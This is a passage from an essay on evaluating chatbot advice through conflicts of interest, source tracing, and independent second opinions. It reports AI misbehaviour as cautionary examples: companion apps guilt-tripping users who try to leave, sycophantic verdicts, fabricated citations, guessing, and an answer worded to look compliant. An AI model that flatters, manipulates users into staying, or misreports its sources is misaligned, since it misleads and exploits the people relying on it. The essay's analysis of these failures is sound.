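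Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value so precisely, and listeners received such full feedback, that listeners could recognize a biased suggestion as a lie in the next round. Cain has his own results to defend, which is the kind of interest Ben Sira had in mind, but readers can check his criticism against the designs of the experiments. Most personal advice also lacks such clear feedback, since someone whose loan goes wrong seldom learns whether the adviser was biased or the business was unlucky.

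It isn't clear how much of this applies to chatbots. Moral licensing requires a conscience that disclosure can relax, and a model may not have one. Users also decide in private and are unlikely to worry about offending the software, so they should feel less pressure to comply. But they probably still fail to discount advice they know is biased. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The suggestions moved their answers substantially, and the warnings made no significant difference. A user who knows that a company profits from a suggestion may likewise be swayed by it.

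### Where a chatbot's interest could lie

A human adviser is usually also the person who gains from the advice. With a chatbot, the speaker and the one who gains are separate, so the question of who gains has to be asked about the model, its training and the company in turn.

An AI model has no salary and needs no food or lodging. It therefore can't break the Didache's rules on food and lodging for visiting apostles and prophets, so its compliance is no evidence of goodwill.

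Training is a more likely source of bias. A model trained partly on users' approval can behave like an adviser who wants to be liked, even if it wants nothing. On a question such as Dana's loan, this is the main bias to worry about, because nobody at the company gains much whether or not she lends the money.

The company needs income, and its sources have changed quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to test advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest paid one, Go, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Tests began in the United States on 9 February. By the end of August, advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That was less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, compared with $96 a year from an American Go subscriber,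 though many of the weekly users lived where ads hadn't yet started. By 21 October, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Google also appears to be planning ads in its Gemini chatbot based on users' conversations. Dosi (2026) reports the plans in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, citing a Google DeepMind job advertisement.

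According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, a labelled ad may appear below an answer. Software selects the ad based on the topic and intent of the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, past chats and stored memories. If several ads are eligible, their order depends partly on advertisers' bids. The company says that this software is separate from the chat model and that advertisers can't alter an answer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI "will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Test Ads in ChatGPT Free and Go Tiers*.

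If this is accurate, the arrangement is better than the one in the coin-jar experiment, where the adviser had the conflict of interest. But the company still gains from conversations that lead towards a purchase. OpenAI launched ads in Britain in August, so if Dana uses the free version, she might see an ad from a lender after reading the advice about her brother. The company could then earn money from her question whichever way it was answered. Even if nobody sold an answer, this would eventually matter if managers choosing between two versions of a model preferred the one that earned more.

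OpenAI has already loosened its rules on who may advertise in ChatGPT. When it began testing ads, it excluded advertisers in health, financial services, dating and politics, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. By August it was accepting some health and finance advertisers, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, and had changed its ad rules four times since March. It still bars ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

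In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is weak reassurance, because listeners in the experiments discounted conflicted advice too little. Users' trust might well have held steady even if the advice had become worse.

### Apps that don't want the user to leave

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a more direct interest in long conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells that users sent to six popular apps. More than a third of the replies discouraged the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They stayed more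 out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment.

One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, showed no manipulative farewells. The technology therefore doesn't make them inevitable, though one app isn't enough to tell whether its business model made the difference.

The Didache's hosts watched for guests who stayed too long. Users can apply a similar test to an app by saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation, without giving a reason, and seeing whether the reply makes it difficult to leave. The app passes if it replies "Good luck tomorrow" and fails if it replies "You're leaving already? I was about to tell you something", which serves only the app. The test takes seconds and doesn't require users to understand the subject under discussion. It can raise a false alarm if the user has just mentioned wanting to hurt themselves, because a good adviser would then try to keep talking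 or put them in touch with someone else.

A chatbot's polite farewell proves little about the rest of its advice. Developers can easily train a model to say goodbye gracefully, and a chatbot that flatters people may never need to stop them from leaving, because they will come back on their own.

### Can something without a character have goodwill?

One objection to this whole line of inquiry is that Ben Sira, Aristotle and Plutarch were asking about someone's character, and a chatbot may not have one. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could rely on his daily walk to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he didn't walk for their sake. On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, which makes betrayal possible. If a model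 has no goodwill, people can rely on it but can't trust it, and looking for signs of its goodwill seems a mistake.

Some religious writers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, argues that AI can't feel empathy and that nobody should present it as a person. It also warns against turning to AI in place of God, since AI, unlike the idols of the Bible, can seem to speak. On this view, a chatbot might explain Ignatius's rules accurately and still be unable to act as a spiritual director. Cassian's elder Apollos could console the young monk by admitting that he had the same temptations, which a chatbot couldn't truthfully say.

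The objection shows that we shouldn't call a chatbot a friend, but the signs are still useful because they only have to help separate bad counsel from good. If a model's verdict on the loan depends on what Dana hopes to hear, it is unreliable, whether the cause is a wish to please, a reward signal or something nobody has identified. Doctors likewise used fever as a sign of illness long before they knew what caused fevers.

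But a pattern of behaviour doesn't fully replace goodwill. A friend who cares about Dana will notice problems she never thought to ask about, and will go on caring in situations no test covered. Someone relying on a pattern of behaviour has evidence only for situations like those in which people have observed it. A model also loses nothing if the food van fails, so it lacks the shared stake that Ben Sira looked for in a counsellor. The company may lose something if bad advice leads to a lawsuit or scandal, but one customer losing her savings is unlikely to cause either.

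Under Baier's distinction, trust belongs with the people who run an AI company, because they can make promises to users and keep or break them. A user can therefore rely on the model while trusting or distrusting the people who made it.

### What the makers promise, and what a user can check

Both leading American developers have published rules on flattery and dependence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, tells the model not to flatter users or try to increase their engagement with it or reliance on it. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is, and it should accept only reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. It can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support. The constitution also says that Anthropic's interests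 should get no special weight in Claude's advice.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revises every few months. Its 2025 editions instruct models not to be sycophantic or change factual answers according to how the user phrases the question. They also forbid models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal and tell them to support users' ties with other people. The company's advertising principles say it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it.

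Users can check these promises to very different degrees.

| Promise | What a user can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model won't flatter | Whether its verdict follows a stated hope | How much approval counted in training |
| It won't encourage dependence | How it responds to a goodbye, or to a plan to ask a friend | Whether the company chose this version because people returned to it more |
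| Ads don't influence answers | Whether ads carry a label and sit apart from the answer | Whether advertising income affects which models the company releases |
| The company doesn't optimise for time spent | Almost nothing | The measures by which it judges its staff and products |

A written rule is some evidence of how a model will behave, because developers train on such rules and critics can quote them back, but it is far from proof. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside researchers can sometimes check more than a single user can. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), for example, used a large-scale analysis to examine who sees the ads. It is much harder to find out whether advertising has gradually changed the answers above them.

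A user can still test whether a company's interest affects a chatbot's advice on questions where that interest is plain. Dana could describe how she uses the chatbot's paid plan and ask whether it is worth keeping. She could then ask again in a new conversation, keeping the price and features the same but changing the company's name to a rival's. If the chatbot recommends keeping its maker's plan and cancelling the rival's, it may be favouring its maker. The two products may differ, though, so she should ask what accounts for the different advice before drawing a conclusion.

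An AI that advises a user to cancel its maker's own subscription gives better evidence of independence than one that reminds the user to take a break. The reminder costs the company almost nothing, while a developer who trained a model to talk people out of subscriptions they don't need would be giving up income. But this evidence covers only questions about money. A model can be fair about its maker's prices and still tell Dana what she hopes to hear about her brother.

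## Tracing a claim to its source

A chatbot that gains nothing from Dana's loan can still repeat a claim from someone who would profit from the loan, such as a lender or a firm that sells food vans. Reporters guard against this by asking where a claim came from. People can often find that out even when they can't judge the claim itself.

### The newsroom's rules

Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, journalists weigh an unnamed source's "track record, position and motive". A source's position limits what they could know. A minister's driver can tell a reporter where the minister went, but probably not what the minister decided there. The Associated Press (2006) likewise told its reporters to ask how a source knows the information is accurate.

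A motive doesn't disqualify a source, since people rarely leak anything without one. The Associated Press (2024) requires reporters to describe an anonymous source's motive where it is relevant, so that readers can allow for it. Cain's experiments suggest that readers won't allow for it enough, so the agency has good reason to have other rules as well.

One of these restricts anonymity. The agency uses anonymous material only if it is information, not opinion or speculation, and is vital to the report. The reporter must have no other way to get it, and the source must be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A manager must also know who the source is and approve the material. The Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* gives the example of whistleblowers who could lose their jobs, or in some countries their lives, if anyone traced the information to them.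 It treats anonymity as less justified for paid spokespeople who find it inconvenient to give their names.

The agency also routinely requires a second source for anonymous material. In rare cases it accepts a single source, when an authoritative figure gives so much detail that nobody could doubt the information. That exception wouldn't be safe for AI advice, because a language model can produce a false detail as easily as a true one. Reuters allows a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation, and it tells reporters to try to disprove a story as well as prove it.

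Newsrooms also have duties to the people they write about. The Associated Press must make significant efforts to reach anyone its report may portray negatively, and give that person reasonable time to answer. If it can't reach them, it must explain in the story what it tried. Ofcom (2017) regulates British broadcasters, including the BBC, and expects them to give anyone they accuse of wrongdoing a timely chance to respond.

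### Six defectors and 108 news reports

In May 2004, the editors of The New York Times published a note criticising the paper's coverage of Iraq before the 2003 invasion. According to VOA (2004), they wrote that reporters had not qualified some articles enough, that editors had not challenged them, and that some staff had been too intent on getting scoops. The doubtful articles described secret terrorist training facilities, weapons factories and aluminium tubes supposedly meant for nuclear weapons. They relied on Iraqi informants, defectors and exiles, who sometimes misinformed both news organisations and US officials.

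A reporter would normally check a defector's story by asking an official. The editors' note acknowledged that officials who wanted to intervene in Iraq had often been eager to confirm what the exiles said. But an official who had heard the story from the same exiles added no new evidence. This is circular reporting, in which a claim appears to gain support as it passes between people who all got it, directly or indirectly, from the same source.

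In a June 2002 letter to a US Senate committee, the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi, listed 108 news reports that cited information from its defectors. On the Media's *Chalabi in Charge*, a 2004 radio interview with the reporter Jonathan Landay, put the number of defectors at six, or 18 reports per defector. The list included reports from The New York Times, The Washington Post, Vanity Fair and papers in Britain and Australia, and news agencies spread the stories further. Landay and his colleagues at Knight Ridder, a newspaper group, found that Chalabi's organisation had fed the same false stories to the press and the Bush administration (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). They wrote that this helped create the impression of multiple sources, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Ignorant Iraqi Intelligence*.

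Reporters who followed the newsroom's rules would have caught much of this. The exiles' motive was obvious, since they wanted Saddam Hussein gone. CIA and FBI officers had interviewed several of the defectors and rejected them as unreliable, prone to exaggeration or coached. Landay doubted that reporters had even Googled the defectors' names, where they could have seen the stories change and grow more sensational from one interview to the next. Massing writes in *Now They Tell Us* that intelligence analysts argued loudly about the defectors' information before the war, but that little of the argument reached the public.

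Many of the articles included a warning that nobody could independently verify the claims, but other outlets repeated them anyway. The Associated Press now requires its staff to get another outlet's anonymously sourced material on the record, or at least confirm it through their own reporting, before using it.

Ben Sira's advice to judge a counsellor subject by subject applies to sources too. The exile group got some things right. Senior officials told Landay that after the invasion it helped the US military identify and arrest insurgents, which may have saved American lives.

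### Grading every link in the chain

Muslim scholars developed a more systematic method for hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Each report carries a chain of transmission, a list of the people who passed it down from the Prophet. Ibn al-Salah, a thirteenth-century scholar in Damascus, wrote the classic textbook definition of a sound report. Such a report has an unbroken chain of transmitters who are all upright and accurate. It does not conflict with what more reliable people transmitted, and it has no hidden defect.

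Hadith critics assessed honesty and accuracy separately. To measure a man's accuracy, they compared his reports with those of other trusted students of the same teacher. If his versions often differed, they graded him as weak, however devout he was. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, whose ninth-century collection is one of the most respected, quotes an earlier critic's complaint that pious men told more untruths in hadith than in anything else, and explains that they did so unintentionally.

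The scholars also looked for gaps, because a transmitter who reported something "from" a famous teacher might have heard it from an unnamed go-between. Muslim generally accepted such a link if the two men had lived at the same time and could have met, while stricter critics wanted evidence that they had.

The method's weakness is that a forger can invent a chain along with a saying. In 1950 the historian Joseph Schacht argued that later scholars had extended many chains back in time by crediting their own views to earlier and earlier authorities. Historians still disagree about how common this was. They compare all the chains for one report. If every chain passes through the same transmitter, the report may depend on that person alone, as the 108 articles depended on six defectors.

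A chatbot resembles an honest transmitter with an uneven memory. When it answers from its training alone, there is no chain of sources to examine, because it usually can't identify the texts it learned a fact from. If a user later asks where a figure came from, it may name a source that merely sounds right. A chatbot that searches the web can supply links, but the chain may still break. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes an answer in which Google's Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page credited "some media outlets" and, in a footnote, cited a Le Monde article that was behind a paywall.

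### Leaving the page

Even when a link works, the reader has to decide whether to believe the page. The researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a site and were misled by official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers soon left the site and opened new tabs to see what others had written about the organisation behind it, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. It works because a site's owners control everything on it but have much less control over what other people publish about them.

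The best controlled classroom study of teaching this skill is *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022). Teachers in an urban American school district gave six 50-minute lessons to 271 high-school students, whom the researchers compared with 228 students in ordinary classes. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online material. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning students at random, so differences between teachers or classes may explain part of the gain.

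A brief reminder had a more limited benefit in a randomised study by Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022). In two online experiments with 5,387 participants, some people saw a pop-up advising them to check other websites. The pop-up led more people to do so, but it improved their judgements of scientific claims only when they didn't already know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy overall, which suggests that many people can check a source if they have a reason to make the effort.

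Chatbots give people less reason to visit a source page, because they supply a finished answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The rest rarely see the page they would need to investigate.

### How often AI citations fail

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four AI assistants 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of all answers. A fifth of the answers had significant accuracy problems.

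| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant errors in 18 to 22% of answers, so Gemini's poor result came mainly from its sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were false or impossible to check, such as attributing a statement to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, while linking to a different broadcaster. The method may explain part of this. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini may have only worded its answers as if it had complied.

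Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that did not exist. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006.

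The raters may have judged harshly, because they worked for broadcasters that compete with AI companies for audiences, and some of those broadcasters are in legal disputes with AI companies. The German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part, reported that the raters didn't know which assistant had written each answer. The differences between assistants are therefore more trustworthy than the overall rate of 45%.

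These figures describe models that companies have since replaced. Answers were already improving in 2025. Among those rated by the BBC alone, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The article also reports that 10% of people in an international survey now used chatbots for news.

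A related fault is answering without knowing. The EBU researchers found that the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. They cite a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, which argues that training and tests reward models for guessing because "I don't know" gets no credit. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining when they couldn't answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

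A rate of 59% covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it isn't the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose, with invented accuracy figures, that one model answers 60% of questions correctly and 59% of the rest incorrectly, and declines to answer the others. Then about 24% of all its replies are wrong, or 28% of the answers it gives. If another model answers only 40% of questions correctly but 4% of the rest incorrectly, about 6% of the answers it gives are wrong. A user who can't check an answer may be better off with the second model, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

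Users can test for this habit without published figures. Dana could ask a chatbot about her own town and mention an invented detail, such as a Thursday market in a street that doesn't exist. If the chatbot describes the stalls, it sometimes guesses, whereas a reply that it can't find the market is mildly reassuring.

### Checking one claim about food vans

Suppose the chatbot advises Dana against the loan because "60% of food vans close within three years" (a figure invented for this example). The advice depends on that figure, so it is the claim to check.

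1. She asks for the page the figure comes from. The name of an organisation isn't enough, because she couldn't look up the figure from that.
2. She opens the link. If the page doesn't exist, she should drop the figure until she finds support for it elsewhere.
3. She searches the page for the number and reads the sentences around it. The page might concern restaurants in Texas, or date from 2009. It might also count vans that their owners sold at a profit as closures.
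4. She leaves the page and searches for its publisher, asking how the publisher could know and what it might want. A site that sells business insurance has a reason to make closures sound common.
5. If the chatbot offers a second citation, she follows both back as far as she can. Two news articles that rely on the same press release count as one source.

The fourth step would have caught a case in the EBU study. Asked why Ukraine's president doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders also found chatbots drawing on sanctioned outlets.

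Dana might be tempted to check whichever link is easiest. Suppose an answer has ten citations and three of them don't support their claims. One check chosen at random has a 30% chance of finding a bad one, and three checks have a chance of

$$1 - \frac{7}{10}\times\frac{6}{9}\times\frac{5}{8} \approx 71\%$$

One good link is therefore weak evidence about the other nine. If Dana has time to check only one claim, she should check the one that would change her decision.

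A true claim can fail these checks. A correct figure may be behind a paywall, and a chatbot may link to the wrong page for a true statement. A missing source is a reason to set a claim aside, but not to believe the opposite. Perplexity made this mistake in the EBU study when it found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

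### True facts and one-sided selections

Even if the figure is accurate, Dana can't learn from a source whether to lend the money. That depends on how much she would mind losing half her savings and how a refusal would affect her brother. Checking sources can correct the facts in an argument, but the judgement can still have any other fault, including flattery.

An adviser can also mislead with facts that are all true. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini based its answer on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. Those pages left out the two constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay so long. Ofcom tells broadcasters to make sure they don't disregard or omit material facts in a way that is unfair to someone. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right while failing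 on context and judgement, and can subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. In simulations, a chatbot that tells only truths can still lead its user to a false belief by choosing which ones to tell.

Checking links won't expose this, because every link will check out. Reuters' advice to try to disprove a story is more useful. Dana can start a new conversation and ask for the strongest sourced facts against the chatbot's recommendation. If the original answer left out important ones, it was incomplete, whatever the reason. The new list will be one-sided too, since she asked for it that way, so she needs to read the two together.

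### The other person's reply

A chatbot's sources are weaker for personal advice than for news. When a user asks about a quarrel, the only source is the user, who has an obvious motive to favor their own side and is describing someone who can't reply. An editor would not print an accusation on that basis, but a chatbot may still give a verdict, as Claude often did in the relationship conversations where it was sycophantic.

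The user knows a great deal about the quarrel, but not all of it equally well. The Associated Press's distinction between information and speculation helps separate what she knows from what she infers. Suppose Dana refuses to lend her brother money, and he then doesn't answer three of her calls. She knows firsthand that he didn't answer. When she tells the chatbot that he is punishing her for protecting her savings, she is speculating about his motive.

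The duty to seek a reply can become a user test, in which the user states the other person's case as that person would.

1. Dana writes down what happened, leaving out anyone's motives.
2. She writes her brother's case in the first person, in words he would accept as his own. It might read: "I've asked my sister for help once in my life. She could have just said no. Instead I heard from Mum that she'd shown my finances to her friend Ruth."
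3. She looks for a fact in his version that counts against her and that she hadn't told the chatbot. If there isn't one, she has probably written her own case in his voice.
4. She pastes both accounts into a new conversation, calls the two people A and B, and asks who has the better case and what each account leaves out.

Showing both accounts at once also helps avoid the tendency of many models to favor whichever party is talking. A changed verdict shows that the first one lacked an important fact, but it doesn't prove flattery, since the chatbot has now been told about Ruth. A careful adviser would have asked for the brother's side, and Dana can look for that question in any conversation about someone who isn't there.

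The test is limited by what she knows about her brother. He may be silent because he is ill, or because the bank has called in another debt, and neither would appear in a version she wrote. A chatbot that drafts his case for her lacks the same facts and may invent others. Where it is safe to ask him, his reply to a message such as "Have I upset you?" is better evidence than any reconstruction.

Asking the other side for their account is sometimes unsafe. A woman leaving a violent partner should not contact him to get his side, and she may already know it by heart because he has made her listen to it for years. Writing it out could persuade her to stay. Journalism standards also allow for exceptions. Under Ofcom's code, the accused should "normally" get a chance to respond. Reuters tells its journalists that the perpetrator of an atrocity may deserve less space than the victims, so a writer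 can state the other side's case fairly without giving it equal weight.

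## Second opinions and whether they are independent

Dana can check every figure behind the chatbot's advice and still be unsure about the loan, because weighing the figures against her savings and her brother's feelings takes judgement. People usually check one person's judgement by asking for a second opinion. Medical researchers have measured how often the second opinion differs from the first, but have found it harder to establish which opinion is right.

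### How often a second doctor changes the diagnosis

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the referral and final diagnoses in the records of 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in 2009 and 2010. The two diagnoses were the same for 36 patients (12%). The final diagnosis was a more precise version of the original for 188 (66%) and distinctly different for 62 (21%).

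Mayo Clinic announced that as many as 88% of patients who come for a second opinion receive a new or refined diagnosis. Three quarters of these diagnoses are refinements, which might mean replacing "joint pain" with a particular kind of arthritis. Primary care providers also tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, so the figures don't apply to ordinary diagnoses. The clinic also stands to gain from a high figure because it provides second opinions, and Ben Sira would have preferred a source with less to gain.

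Results are less dramatic for patients who seek a second opinion themselves. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. In those that reported diagnoses for general medical problems, the second doctor confirmed 50 to 57% of the diagnoses and changed 13 to 15%.

How often a second opinion changes the first varies a great deal with the illness and with what counts as a change. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, 147 of 173 patients arrived without any diagnosis, and doctors found one for only 21 of them. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, the two diagnoses matched for 53% of 485 patients, and the second opinion found a problem outside the spine in 18%. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* counted only changes of diagnosis that altered treatment and were likely to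 affect the patient's health, and found them in 13 of 120 cancer cases (11%). *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) cites an earlier review in which second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12 to 69% of cases.

### Why a changed diagnosis may not be a corrected one

The Mayo researchers counted any difference between the first and final diagnoses as an error in the first. This assumes that the last doctor was right. The last doctor often has an advantage, since new symptoms or test results may have appeared by then. In that case, the first doctor may have reasoned well from the evidence available, and we learn little from the change about the value of asking someone else.

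The second doctor can also be the one who is wrong. Jahanzeb describes an American survey of 238 men with prostate cancer, in which urologists recommended surgery to 71% of patients at the first opinion and 91% at the second, including patients with low-risk disease. The men who sought another opinion may have been better candidates for surgery, or they may have found doctors who were keener to operate.

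Researchers need a standard outside both opinions to tell whether a second opinion corrected the first or only changed it. Some studies have one. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancer, 35% of the first consultations didn't follow clinical guidelines, and second opinions improved the plan in 57% of cases. In an American study of women who sought another reading of their breast scans, the first reading had missed 35% of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed. These results are better evidence that second opinions help than counts of disagreements are.

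Most of the research lacks such a standard. None of the 33 studies that Greenfield and colleagues reviewed had a control group, and few tracked patients' outcomes. According to the review's summary, discrepancies could have had a major impact on patients "in up to 58% of cases", but that figure is a share of the discrepancies in one lung cancer study (53 of 91), not of its patients. By Jahanzeb's account of the same study, 28% of its patients had a discrepancy that serious.

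Patients generally like second opinions. In one Israeli survey, 91% of those who had sought one preferred it to the first. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was better, because many had sought a second opinion after a doctor disappointed them. Satisfaction with a chatbot is also weak evidence that its advice is good.

### When the second doctor has heard the first opinion

Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, gave questionnaires to 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel. Each questionnaire described eight imaginary patients and some possible treatments. In each specialty, only one of the two groups of doctors also read what another physician had advised.

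Surgeons who read that a colleague had suggested an intervention had 1.44 times the odds of choosing more interventionist treatment, compared with surgeons who hadn't read this. If half of the surgeons would otherwise have chosen such treatment, this would raise the share to 59%. The neurologists showed no clear effect (1.09 times the odds), and experience made no difference in either specialty.

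A colleague's view is also information, so some of the surgeons' shift may have been sensible. But once a second surgeon has heard the first recommendation, the patient can't find out whether that surgeon would have recommended the operation independently.

Doctors may also hold back their disagreement. In interviews that Jahanzeb summarises, 26 Dutch cancer specialists said they avoided mentioning minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. When a second doctor appears to agree with the first, the patient may therefore not be hearing everything the second doctor thinks.

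A second opinion is independent if the adviser formed it without knowing the first and its errors are unrelated to the first adviser's. Hearing counsellors separately, as Hobbes recommended, keeps them from copying each other, but it doesn't help if they learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

### Four hundred prophets

The story of Micaiah in 1 Kings 22 contains both problems. King Ahab of Israel wants to capture the town of Ramoth-gilead, and about 400 prophets tell him to attack. His ally Jehoshaphat, the king of Judah, asks whether there is anyone else to consult. Ahab admits there is one more prophet, Micaiah, whom he hates for never prophesying anything good about him. The messenger who fetches Micaiah tells him what the others have said and urges him to say the same.

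Micaiah repeats their advice at first, apparently in mockery, until Ahab orders him to tell the truth. He then says he has seen Israel scattered over the hills like sheep without a shepherd. He also says the others agree because God has let one lying spirit speak through all of them. Since the four hundred prophets share one source, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one prophet's word, just as the circular reports about Iraq were no stronger evidence than the claims of the defectors behind them. Ahab imprisons Micaiah, goes into battle and dies from a stray arrow.

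On page 89a of the tractate Sanhedrin in the Babylonian Talmud, the rabbis discuss whether Zedekiah, a leader of the 400, was to blame when a spirit had deceived him. They answer that he should have applied Rabbi Isaac's rule that several prophets may receive the same message but no two deliver it in the same words. Obadiah and Jeremiah, for example, both tell the nation of Edom that its pride has deceived it, but in different words. The 400 all spoke alike, so by this rule they had received no prophecy. In the Talmud's retelling, Jehoshaphat asked for another prophet because he knew the rule from his grandfather's house.

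Rabbi Isaac's rule is a good one for human witnesses, and police and teachers still suspect copying when two statements match word for word. It needs care with chatbots, because the same language model usually words its answer differently each time, even when it repeats the same mistake, so different wording is no evidence of independence. A shared odd detail is more revealing. If Dana reads in two chatbots' answers that exactly 60% of food vans close within three years, both answers probably draw on the same source.

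Dissent alone didn't make Micaiah's warning good evidence. If Ahab was right that Micaiah always foretold disaster for him, Micaiah would have given the same warning before a battle Ahab was going to win.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68).

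Now suppose each is just as accurate as before, but both are wrong in 12% of cases. Each is then wrong alone in 8%, and both are right in 72%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| They disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 94% | 86% |
| Share of one adviser's mistakes that the other exposes | 80% | 40% |

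One adviser alone was right 80% of the time, so agreement adds 14 percentage points in the first case and 6 in the second. The person asking can't tell from a single agreement which case applies. Advisers who share errors will seem more reassuring because they agree more often.

When two equally accurate advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right, whether or not they tend to share errors. A user who isn't sure how independent the advisers are should therefore take disagreement seriously and give less weight to agreement.

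Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that separates the two causes of joint mistakes:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the advisers' error rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. If both error rates are 0.2 and the errors are unrelated, both advisers will be wrong 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 adds 8 percentage points, for a total of 12%.

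Agreement is stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, because two advisers who are both wrong may give different wrong answers. If there are four options, errors are independent and the wrong answers are equally likely, the same two advisers would be right 98% of the time when they agree. "Should I lend the money?" has only two answers, so two advisers who are both wrong will agree.

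### How far AI models share their mistakes

The largest study of this question is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It examined cases in which two models both answered a multiple-choice exam question incorrectly, using two public collections of answers. In the collection covering 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would have picked the same one a third of the time. The actual models did so 60% of the time. In the other collection, covering 349 models, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

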